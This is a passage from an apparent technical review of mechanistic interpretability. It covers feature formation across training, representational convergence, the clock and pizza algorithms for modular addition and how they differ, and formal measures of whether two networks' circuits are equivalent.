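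However, the crosscoder is itself trained from a random seed. Bayazit and colleagues trained it with three seeds and reconstruction was consistently good, but the results on ordinary autoencoders show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same features. The broad trend they found from tokens to grammar is therefore more reliable than the history of any one feature.

Other work suggests that features form in an orderly sequence. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders to find that most features begin to form around one point in training and that more complex ones form later. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report thresholds in both training time and model size at which features in particular subject areas appear.

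A feature can also be present before the network uses it. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) examined use in seven models, at eight checkpoints each. They split each layer's activations into components with four standard methods, gave every component a weight between 0 and 1, and put the weighted reconstruction back into the model. Weights chosen to reproduce the activations kept 73% of the total possible weight, while weights chosen to preserve the model's predictions kept 6.6% and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. The second reconstruction missed about 96% of the variation in the activations.

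The study shows how well the selected components preserve predictions at each checkpoint. The disturbance to predictions grew during training in the three Pythia models but shrank in EuroBERT-210M. Because there was only one run per model, this difference could come from the design, the data or the seed. Despite its title, the study doesn't identify when a concept becomes sufficient or follow individual concepts between checkpoints.

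### Do larger models converge?

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks represent the world more similarly as they improve. They compared networks by checking whether the same inputs are nearest neighbours in each, which doesn't depend on how either network's space is rotated. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. They also compared language models given captions with vision models given the matching images. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models.

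Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. But the agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

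Paulo and Belrose say that autoencoders seem to diverge with scale. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, since the scale they describe is dictionary size, and two networks can represent the same inputs as similar even if autoencoders divide their activations into different features.

Two networks can have identical representations but different circuits, because different computations can produce the same result. Suppose two heads add 3 and 1 to a direction in the residual stream in one network, and 2 and 2 in another. The total is 4 in both, but removing the first head reduces it by 3 in the first network and by 2 in the second. Similarity scores can also miss differences that affect predictions. Bernas and colleagues' results suggest that a network's predictions can depend on a small part of the variation in its activations, so two networks could agree on most of that variation but differ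 in the part they use.

McCann's small model provides a direct but limited test. After rotation, the activations of different runs agreed closely. McCann then aligned each run's heads and neurons with those of the first run and compared the effects of removing each of ten components. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the runs had identical input and output weights. With ten components, a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.9, and imperfect alignment would also lower the correlation. The result is still a reason to test circuits by intervention in each run, even when the activations are similar.

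## Modular addition: the clock and pizza algorithms

Researchers have almost completely explained how small networks do modular addition, so these networks offer a direct test of whether similar representations imply the same computation. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face $p$ is 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. Networks trained on this task often place the numbers on circles, as a clock does, but they don't all use the circles in the same way.

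### The clock adds angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers with $p$ = 113. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, later named this algorithm the clock. The network first turns each number $t$ into a point on a circle:

$$t \;\rightarrow\; (\cos wt,\ \sin wt), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

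The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. With $p$ = 12 and $k$ = 1, consecutive numbers are 30° apart, as on a real clock. With $k$ = 5, they are 150° apart, so the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on.

To add $a$ and $b$, the network adds their angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb$$

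It then compares the result with the position of each possible answer $c$, which gives the logit

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

For 10 + 3 with $k$ = 1, the angles 300° and 90° add to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The logit of 1 is cos 0° = 1, and the logits of its neighbours 0 and 2 are both cos 30°, or 0.87.

The comparison with $c$ is linear, because $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ can be fixed weights. Adding the angles is harder, because every term multiplies a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. Attention can do this multiplication, since a head's output is an attention weight times a value, and both can vary with the input. In each of two heads of Nanda and colleagues' four-head network, the weights and values vary at the same single frequency, so the output contains the products in the angle-addition identities.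 The other two heads mostly amplify the embeddings (the vectors that represent the numbers). The network uses five frequencies, but the first two heads multiply at only two of them, so the MLP layer presumably supplies the other products.

One frequency is rarely enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With $p$ = 113 and $k$ = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets a logit of 0.998, almost as high as the right one. At $k$ = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two circles' logits rules it out. The sum over all five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

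### The pizza uses midpoints

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with constant attention, in which every head gives the two numbers the same weight whatever they are. Such a network can't multiply through attention. It can easily average the two points, though, and the midpoint is

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum. The region nearest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name pizza. To find the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, which also makes the two ends of the line equivalent: 15° doubles to 30°, and 195° doubles to 390°.

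Doubling an angle takes only absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. If the midpoint is $(x, y)$, then

$$|x|-|y| \;\approx\; \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b)$$
$$\frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2} \;\approx\; \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\sin w(a+b)$$

An MLP layer can compute these easily. Its usual nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and $|x|$ is ReLU$(x)$ + ReLU$(-x)$. Comparing the result with each $c$, as the clock does, gives

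$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

For 10 + 3 with $k$ = 1, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15° and a distance of 0.26 from the centre. The two absolute-value formulas turn it into (0.18, 0.09), at an angle of 27°. This is closer to the angle for 1, which is 30°, than to the angle for any other number, so the answer is right, but the signal is weak. With exact doubling, the correct answer's logit would be 0.26, compared with 1 for the clock.

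A second circle, with $k = 5$, makes up for this. The numbers 10 and 3 are at 60° and 90° on it, so their midpoint is far from the centre and the logit of 1 is 0.97. Adding the logits from the two circles gives 1 a total of 1.22, and no other answer gets more than 0.61.

Trained networks double the angle more accurately than the two formulas above. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that each neuron responds to midpoints in one direction, at some angle $\phi$, and writes its output at twice that angle. Summing over many neurons approximates an integral, much as adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve:

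$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

In the network they studied most closely, the sum was within 3 to 5% of the integral.

### Opposite points

The pizza algorithm fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. With $p$ = 12 and $k$ = 1, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Every logit is zero for both pairs. Other frequencies don't help. For 1 and 7, the inputs are still opposite at odd frequencies, and at even frequencies the answers 8 and 2 share a position, so their logits are equal. No two numbers are exactly opposite when $p$ is odd, but with $p$ = 59 the extra factor in the pizza algorithm's logit can still fall to about 0.03.

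Zhong and colleagues found that networks partly compensate with an additional circle at twice the frequency, where numbers that were nearly opposite become neighbours. It contributes

$$-\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

For 1 and 7, the first cosine is −1, so the additional circle gives the right answer a logit of 1, while the original circle gives it 0. Removing these additional circles from a fully trained network lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the circles help early in training and that weight decay later prunes them.

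The doubled frequencies had a larger effect in Yip and colleagues' main network, which was also trained with constant attention. Its full logits fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula ($R^2$ = 0.98 against 0.86), but the part of the logits that comes from absolute values fitted the pizza formula better (0.99 against 0.85). Good agreement with the clock formula therefore doesn't prove that a network multiplies as the clock algorithm does. Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 and Zhong and colleagues used 2, which is consistent with the idea that weight decay removes the correction.

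### Two networks with similar circles

Zhong and colleagues compared in detail two one-layer transformers trained with $p$ = 59. Model A has constant attention and Model B has ordinary attention. All their measurements indicate that Model A uses the pizza algorithm and Model B uses the clock algorithm, though the paper mistakenly swaps these labels at one point.

To tell the algorithms apart automatically, they defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the two inputs:

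$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\text{sim}\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

Here $Q_{abc}$ is the logit of answer $c$ for inputs $a$ and $b$, and $S$ is a random sample of 100 such triples. The logits in the pizza algorithm depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients with respect to each embedding are equal. The clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings together, so the gradients generally differ.

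Distance irrelevance tests for the pizza's extra factor, which depends on $a - b$:

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\text{std}_i\,(L_{i,\,i+d})}{\text{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}$$

where $L_{i,j}$ is the logit of the correct answer to $i + j$, and std is the standard deviation. The numerator measures how much correct logits vary among pairs that are the same distance apart. A value near 0 means that distance explains nearly everything, as in the pizza, and a value near 1 means that it explains almost nothing. Pizzas typically score below 0.4 and clocks above it.

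| Measure | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles only | 91.4% | 100% |

Model A's gradient symmetricity is weak evidence of which algorithm it learned, because constant attention adds the two embeddings before the MLP layer, which would make the gradients nearly equal whatever the network learned. Distance irrelevance is better evidence, because the architecture doesn't force the logits to depend on $a - b$ as they do.

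The researchers then isolated each of Model A's three main circles and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Even the wrong formula should score fairly high, since the two differ by only one factor and their logits have a correlation of about 0.90. Using only its first circle, Model A was right on 32.8% of inputs, and it failed completely at particular values of $a - b$, as the pizza formula predicts.

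The clock formula fits Model B less well. It implies that the correct answer's logit is always the same, but when the researchers isolated a circle, that logit varied with $a + b$. They suspect that the final comparison with $c$ is imperfect without the other circles.

### Attention and width mainly decide the algorithm

People often summarise this work by saying that the random seed picks the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues do list initialisation among the things that can change it, but their main experiment points to the architecture. They varied an attention rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and replaced each attention matrix $M$ with

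$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. At $\alpha$ = 0 attention is constant, as in Model A, and at $\alpha$ = 1 it is ordinary, as in Model B. (Yip and colleagues reverse the two ends in their summary.)

One-layer transformers of width 128 learned the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high rates, with a sharp boundary between them. When the researchers varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock algorithm, and the boundary was almost a straight line. They explain that extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while an attention weight is still a single number. Both algorithms and the same change between them appeared when the researchers used another activation function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings or added an equals sign to the input.

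The seed can still matter, especially near the boundary, where some networks may combine clock circles with pizza circles. At a width of 1,024 with ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues needed several tries to train a network that used the pizza algorithm. In the main experiment they drew a new attention rate for each run, so the results don't show how often two seeds lead to different algorithms at the same settings.

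Yip and colleagues' 151 constant-attention networks come closer to such a test because they differ only in seed. In 100 of them, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and in another 27, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons were exceptions. Of the 100, 78 also closely followed the angle-doubling pattern at every frequency they used. Most seeds therefore led to the same procedure when the architecture was fixed. Yip and colleagues did not identify a different algorithm in the other networks, which may follow the same procedure less cleanly or do something else.

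The algorithm can also change within a run. Zhong and colleagues followed a network with ordinary attention and saw a pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the network first memorised its training examples, then formed the clock circuit between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on new examples jumped only after that, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. All five of their seeds went through these phases. They finished memorising at about the same time, but their accuracy on new examples jumped at different times. A researcher who looked only at accuracy just before the jump would conclude that the network had no general method, although the circuit had already formed.

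### Networks without clear circles

The distinction between clocks and pizzas applies to only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Of the one-layer transformers, 34.31% had circular embeddings. The share was 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. The other networks also reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, but their embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

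These percentages probably understate how many networks use circles. The researchers counted an embedding as circular only if its first four principal components (the directions in which it varies most) were almost pure waves of a single frequency, but principal components can mix two circles of similar size. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for each frequency directly, partly because they had found that principal components show the circles only approximately.

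How a network combines its inputs also affects which algorithm it learns. Zhong and colleagues trained several simpler networks without attention, and those that added the two embeddings tended towards the pizza algorithm. When a network with one hidden layer received the embeddings side by side, circles were less common and distance irrelevance was very high, even though the network had no attention to multiply them. Constant attention is therefore not enough to predict the pizza algorithm unless the network also adds its inputs.

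### What the seed does decide

The seed has a clear effect on which frequencies a network uses. Nanda and colleagues trained the same transformer from five seeds, and all five learned the clock:

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No two runs share more than one frequency. Across the ten pairs of runs, there are three shared frequencies in total. About 2.8 would be expected if each run chose the same number of frequencies at random from the 56 possible ones. Yip and colleagues found the same for the pizza algorithm. Most of their 151 networks used three to five frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the possible values.

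For a prime $p$, no frequency suits the task better than another. Relabeling every number $t$ as $3t$ keeps all the sums correct but changes the frequency of each circle. The choice of frequencies is therefore as arbitrary as the numbering of attention heads, and a different set of frequencies is not a sign of instability.

Ding and colleagues tested whether a network's initial weights predict which frequencies survive training. They trained networks with two hidden layers and measured the strength of each frequency in the random embedding before training. Over ten embeddings with 50 runs each, the correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. Strengthening one frequency made it survive almost every time, and weakening it well below the average usually eliminated it. This is good evidence that initial strength affects which frequencies survive, but it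 does not fully determine them, because runs with the same embedding but different weights elsewhere and different training data could end with different frequencies.

Ding and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a frequency would survive, using its strength and early growth, with an accuracy of 83.8%. With $p$ = 59 there are 29 frequencies, and only three to five survive, so predicting that every frequency will die would be right 83 to 90% of the time. Unless they balanced the surviving and dying frequencies, the classifier does no better than that.

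### Competition within a neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the starting weights can determine which frequency a neuron learns. The network has one hidden layer of 512 neurons and is trained on addition modulo $p$ = 23. Each neuron's input and output weights start out random, so they contain a mixture of all 11 frequencies, but by the end of training essentially one remains.

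For one frequency in one neuron, let $\alpha$ be its strength in the input weights and $\beta$ its strength in the output weights. Let $D$ be the misalignment, the difference between twice the input wave's angle and the output wave's angle. Early in training,

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

A frequency grows faster if it is already strong and well aligned. Suppose two frequencies have the same strength, with misalignments of 0° and 60°. Since cos 60° is 0.5, the aligned one initially grows twice as fast, and its lead then widens because growth increases with strength. Training also pulls the misalignment $D$ towards zero, but the frequency that started closer usually dominates before the others align. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably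 comes to dominate the neuron.

Their proof assumes very small starting weights, training on every possible pair and neurons that square their input, but their experiments with ReLU neurons also showed one dominant frequency per neuron. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the statistics of the training data rather than assuming in advance that waves are the right description. They also find that the initial weights determine which frequency dominates each neuron. In their account, weight decay sets a threshold, and neurons that grow too slowly to pass it shrink towards zero.

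This competition doesn't fully explain which frequencies a whole network uses. In He and colleagues' wide network, each of the 11 frequencies survived in at least one neuron, so the starting weights determined only which neuron used which frequency. The networks that Nanda, Yip, Ding and their colleagues studied kept only a few frequencies. This may be because neurons in those networks receive the numbers through a shared embedding, so a frequency that disappears from the embedding is lost to all of them. In He and colleagues' main experiments, each neuron instead has its own weight for every number.

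A neuron doesn't have to settle on a frequency. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) proves that for any prime $p$ of at least 5, a single ReLU neuron can shut down permanently during training with its weights spread over every frequency. In the simplest construction, the neuron initially responds only to 0 + 0. Training reduces that response to zero, which leaves no gradient to change the weights. Each frequency then has an equal share of $2/(p-1)$, or about 9% for $p$ = 23. An appendix that GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited adds a case in which the neuron stays active but only memorises one sum.

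Both outcomes have a positive probability under ordinary random initialisation. They don't contradict the theorem of He and colleagues, which covers neurons that square their input and so have no range where they stop responding. Memana's neuron also trains alone and without weight decay, and one neuron can't learn the whole addition table. In a wide network, other neurons could still learn the frequencies it misses.

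## Whether clock and pizza are one algorithm

Clock and pizza networks are the best-known counterexample to the idea that similar networks learn similar circuits. Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers, several of them at McGill University, argue that it fails because both kinds of network run the same algorithm. Their case depends on both experiments and what counts as the same algorithm.

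### From single neurons to the Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. In the first layer, they found that the input to most neurons, before ReLU, is close to

$$N(a,b)=\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\psi)$$

Both waves have the same frequency. The phases $\varphi$ and $\psi$ determine which value of $a$ and which value of $b$ the neuron responds to most. McCracken and colleagues call a neuron of this form a simple neuron. Neurons with different frequencies look different, but when $p$ is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into 1. After relabelling, neurons from a clock, a pizza and an MLP look alike.

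A neuron of this kind responds similarly to some groups of numbers. With $p$ = 12 and frequency 3, the wave $\cos wa$ has the same value at 0, 4 and 8. These numbers form a coset, because they all leave the same remainder when divided by 4. With $p$ = 13 and the same frequency, the values at 0, 4 and 8 are 1, 0.89 and 0.57, which are similar but not equal. McCracken and colleagues call a group of numbers with similar wave values an approximate coset.

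The Chinese Remainder Theorem gives conditions under which remainders identify a number. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. In the approximate version that McCracken and colleagues propose, each frequency favours an approximate coset of possible answers, and the network adds up the contributions of several frequencies so that one answer stands out.

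They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses $m$ random frequencies, the right answer's logit beats every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For $p$ = 59, $\rho$ = 0.9 and $\delta$ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. The required number grows only logarithmically with $p$, as did the number of frequencies McCracken and colleagues counted in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs. In the proof, however, every frequency has the clock's logit, without the pizza's extra factor.

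Experiments support the simple-neuron description. In MLPs, replacing every neuron's input with fitted waves kept accuracy at 100%. In transformers, the layers after the first also needed waves in $a+b$. When $p$ was 66, networks favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66 and so produce exact cosets, as the comparison with the theorem suggests.

The claim of a universal algorithm is less well supported than these findings. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons respond only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that their definition is so broad that any neuron driven by a wave satisfies it. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem describes how a network combines its frequencies, and clock and pizza networks were already known to do that in the same way, by adding the logits from several circles. The two are supposed to differ in how they process a single frequency.

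### A disc or a torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) address the step within a frequency by comparing four designs, all with $p$ = 59. Two are transformers, one with constant attention (the pizza design) and one with ordinary attention (the clock design). The other two are MLPs: MLP-Add receives the sum of the two embeddings, and MLP-Concat receives them side by side.

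Their theorem concerns all the simple neurons that share one frequency. If each neuron's two phases are equal, its input is

$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi) = (\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\varphi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\varphi$$

Only $\varphi$ differs between neurons, so the group depends on two numbers, $\cos wa+\cos wb$ and $\sin wa+\sin wb$. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs of inputs they fill a disc. If the two phases are independent, the group depends on four numbers, $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$. These give one point on a circle for $a$ and another for $b$, and the pairs of points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two points maps the torus onto the disc.

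The clock fits neither case. Its neurons would receive $\cos w(a+b)$, which cannot be written as a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

To test this, they used the fact that a neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when $a=b$. They trained 703 networks of each design and recorded where each neuron's response peaked, along with the centre of mass of its responses. The neurons clustered near $a=b$ in both attention designs but spread widely in MLP-Concat. They compared designs using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The MMD between the two attention designs was 0.0237 for the peaks and 0.0181 for the centres of mass. Their appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for the same comparisons, which are still the smallest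 values for any pair of designs.

Another test counted loops in the set of points formed by the neurons' inputs. A disc has no loops, a circle has one and a torus has two. With 100 seeds for each design and depth, the first layer was mostly a disc in both attention designs and in MLP-Add, and a torus in MLP-Concat. Later layers contained discs and circles, in nearly the same proportions for the two attention designs. The method can miss small holes, and when the researchers checked some of the discs in the logits by hand, every one was a ring. A clock's circle has a large hole, so the method is unlikely to have missed one in the first layer.

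The most direct evidence comes from two of Zhong and colleagues' own networks, one pizza and one clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded them and examined one frequency in each. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, as expected for a disc.

The theorem assumes that a neuron's input contains no product of the two numbers, so it is not evidence against the clock. Three of the four architectures guarantee this, because an MLP's first layer and constant attention can only add a term that depends on $a$ to one that depends on $b$. Only networks with ordinary attention could have broken the assumption, and a few of their neurons did. Those neurons also received a wave in $a+b$, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the attention heads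 in their network multiplied at only two of its five frequencies.

### The case for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues define the pizza by its output pattern, in which the correct logit shrinks as the inputs approach opposite points on the circle, and explicitly not by the circuit that produces the pattern. A disc in the first layer is therefore not enough to make a network a pizza, because later weights could remove the logit's dependence on the distance between the inputs. Yip and colleagues' main network had constant attention, yet its full logits fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula.

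On that definition, the relevant evidence is the networks' scores on Zhong and colleagues' two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed both in their appendix. For gradient symmetricity, they used every combination of inputs and answer instead of a random 100. The table shows the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between designs.

| Designs compared | Peak responses | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
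|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Add | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Ordinary attention and MLP-Add | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Concat | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Ordinary attention and MLP-Concat | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

The two attention designs are the closest pair on every measure, but they clearly differ. The appendix describes the distance between them as small, although its table lists the difference in gradient symmetricity as "very strong". It also describes the attention designs as far from MLP-Add on these measures, which counts against the claim that all three do nearly the same thing.

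Distance irrelevance distinguishes the two designs better than gradient symmetricity does, because constant attention by itself raises gradient symmetricity. Even so, the designs differ only moderately in distance irrelevance and overlap a good deal, and neither measure always separates them. Networks with ordinary attention vary widely in where they fall between the two MLP designs, depending partly on how far their neurons' phases have moved apart.

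Zhong and colleagues have better evidence from isolating single circles. Their clock network's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$, whereas their pizza network failed at particular values of $a-b$. If the clock network worked only from the disc, its signal should also have been weak for nearly opposite inputs. The remaining 1% of variation in its neurons' inputs may matter more than its size suggests, or attention may pass some products to the output without going through the neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' tests would not detect the second possibility, since they measure only the neurons' inputs and the final logits.

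The differences in where neurons respond are also statistically significant (p < 0.0001 for the peaks and p = 0.0084 for the centres of mass), but this is weaker support than it seems. The test used 20,000 points drawn from the pooled neurons of 703 networks per design and treated them as independent, although neurons from one network share its training history. With so many points, even a trivial difference would be significant. The learning rate was also three times as high with ordinary attention, and the weight decay was 25 times as strong, so some of the difference may not be due to attention.

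Training settings also limit the claim that clocks never arise. Zhong and colleagues used much stronger weight decay and saw a sharper boundary between the two types. However, McCracken and colleagues tried 12 strengths of weight decay, and simple neurons best described the first layer at every strength. These results seem to fit a continuum better than two separate types. In this continuum, most first-layer neurons start from the disc, and networks differ in how much attention adds to it and how much the output still depends on $a-b$. Zhong and colleagues also suggested that some networks are hybrids.

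### Clock-like scores without attention

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to favour the clock. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 with a range of learning rules, each combining a method for assigning credit to neurons with an optimizer. In their main comparison, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed of every rule, higher than the 0.85 of Zhong and colleagues' clock network. Adding the pizza formula to a fit that already contained the clock formula explained at most another 0.12% of the variation in the logits. On artificial pizza logits, the same step explained another 19%.

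The architecture explains most of the apparent conflict. Sager and colleagues' networks are MLPs with two hidden layers and no attention, and they receive the two numbers side by side. The closest of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' designs is MLP-Concat, which also has very high distance irrelevance. Its first layer forms a torus, which keeps the two numbers separate, so no information is lost when they are opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues had already found high scores in a network that received its embeddings side by side. MLP-Concat isn't an exact match, because it learns an embedding shared by both numbers and Sager and colleagues' networks don't.

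High distance irrelevance therefore shows only that the correct logit hardly depends on the distance between the inputs. A network can achieve that in more than one way, so it need not multiply through attention as the original clock does.

Sager and colleagues also separate the algorithm from the neurons that carry it out. Standard training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, while a rule that gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size spread it over about 254. The logits of networks trained with different rules correlated at 0.43 to 0.47, about the same as the 0.45 between networks trained with the standard rule from different seeds, and the researchers conclude that the algorithm stayed the same. The clock formula explained only 57% of the variation in the standard networks' logits, but by itself it got every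 held-out sum right.

### What counts as the same algorithm

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of points. A programmer can implement that search with either a linked list or a queue, and McCracken and colleagues allow that "very different pizza or clock circuits" may likewise implement the shared algorithm. Zhong and colleagues use "algorithm" for what happens at each frequency, where a clock and a pizza can differ even if both neural networks combine their frequencies in the same way.

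Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two attention designs share an algorithm and also have equivalent representations. For the first layer, their evidence is good. They then propose that all four designs approximate a single map from the torus to the circle:

$$(\cos wa,\sin wa,\cos wb,\sin wb)\rightarrow(\cos w(a+b),\sin w(a+b))$$

But this map is just modular addition written in terms of circles. Any network that places its inputs and answers on circles and adds correctly must approximate it, so a shared map is weak evidence of how each network computes it.

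The right description depends on what a researcher wants to predict. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem predicts roughly how many frequencies a network needs, but not which sums will fail when an experimenter removes all circles but one. Those failures depend on whether the factor in $a-b$ is present, so the difference between clock and pizza matters for predicting them, even if it is a matter of degree.

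### A formal definition of equivalence

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* offers a way to make the question precise. The paper calls a description of a network's computation an interpretation, and any network that fits the description an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. To allow for near misses, the paper measures the distance between the two sets of implementations:

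$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)=d_H\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\ \Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big)$$

Here $\Pi_i$ is the set of permitted ways to match a network's parts to the variables in interpretation $A_i$, and $\Pi_i^{-1}(A_i)$ is the resulting set of implementations. The Hausdorff distance $d_H$ between two sets is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. For example, the distance between {0, 1} and {0, 1, 5} is 4, because the member of {0, 1} nearest to 5 is 1.

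The definition works only at a fixed level of detail. The paper proves that if any level is allowed, any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent. One of its constructions runs two circuits side by side and averages their answers. Both circuits are then valid descriptions of the combined network, even if one is a clock and the other a pizza.

Nobody can list every implementation, so the paper estimates equivalence with a score called congruity. For networks $h_1$ and $h_2$, the procedure is:

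1. Make a variant of $h_1$ by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Check whether $h_1$'s internal representations are at least as close to the variant's as to those of $h_2$. Closeness means how well a linear map can turn each set of representations into the other.
3. Do the same starting from $h_2$, and repeat both checks many times.

If each network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, the score is 0. If its variants are no closer than the other network is, each check succeeds about half the time and the score is 1.

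The paper tested congruity on six hand-written programs that check whether a list is a permutation, with 100 networks implementing each. Networks that shared a program scored high. Different programs that both sort the list averaged 0.43, while a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01, so the score can also reflect partial similarity. On the IOI task, comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, while comparisons within each family averaged 0.73 and 0.92. Two Pythia models scored higher than that with a GPT-2 model, and the paper gives no full explanation for this.

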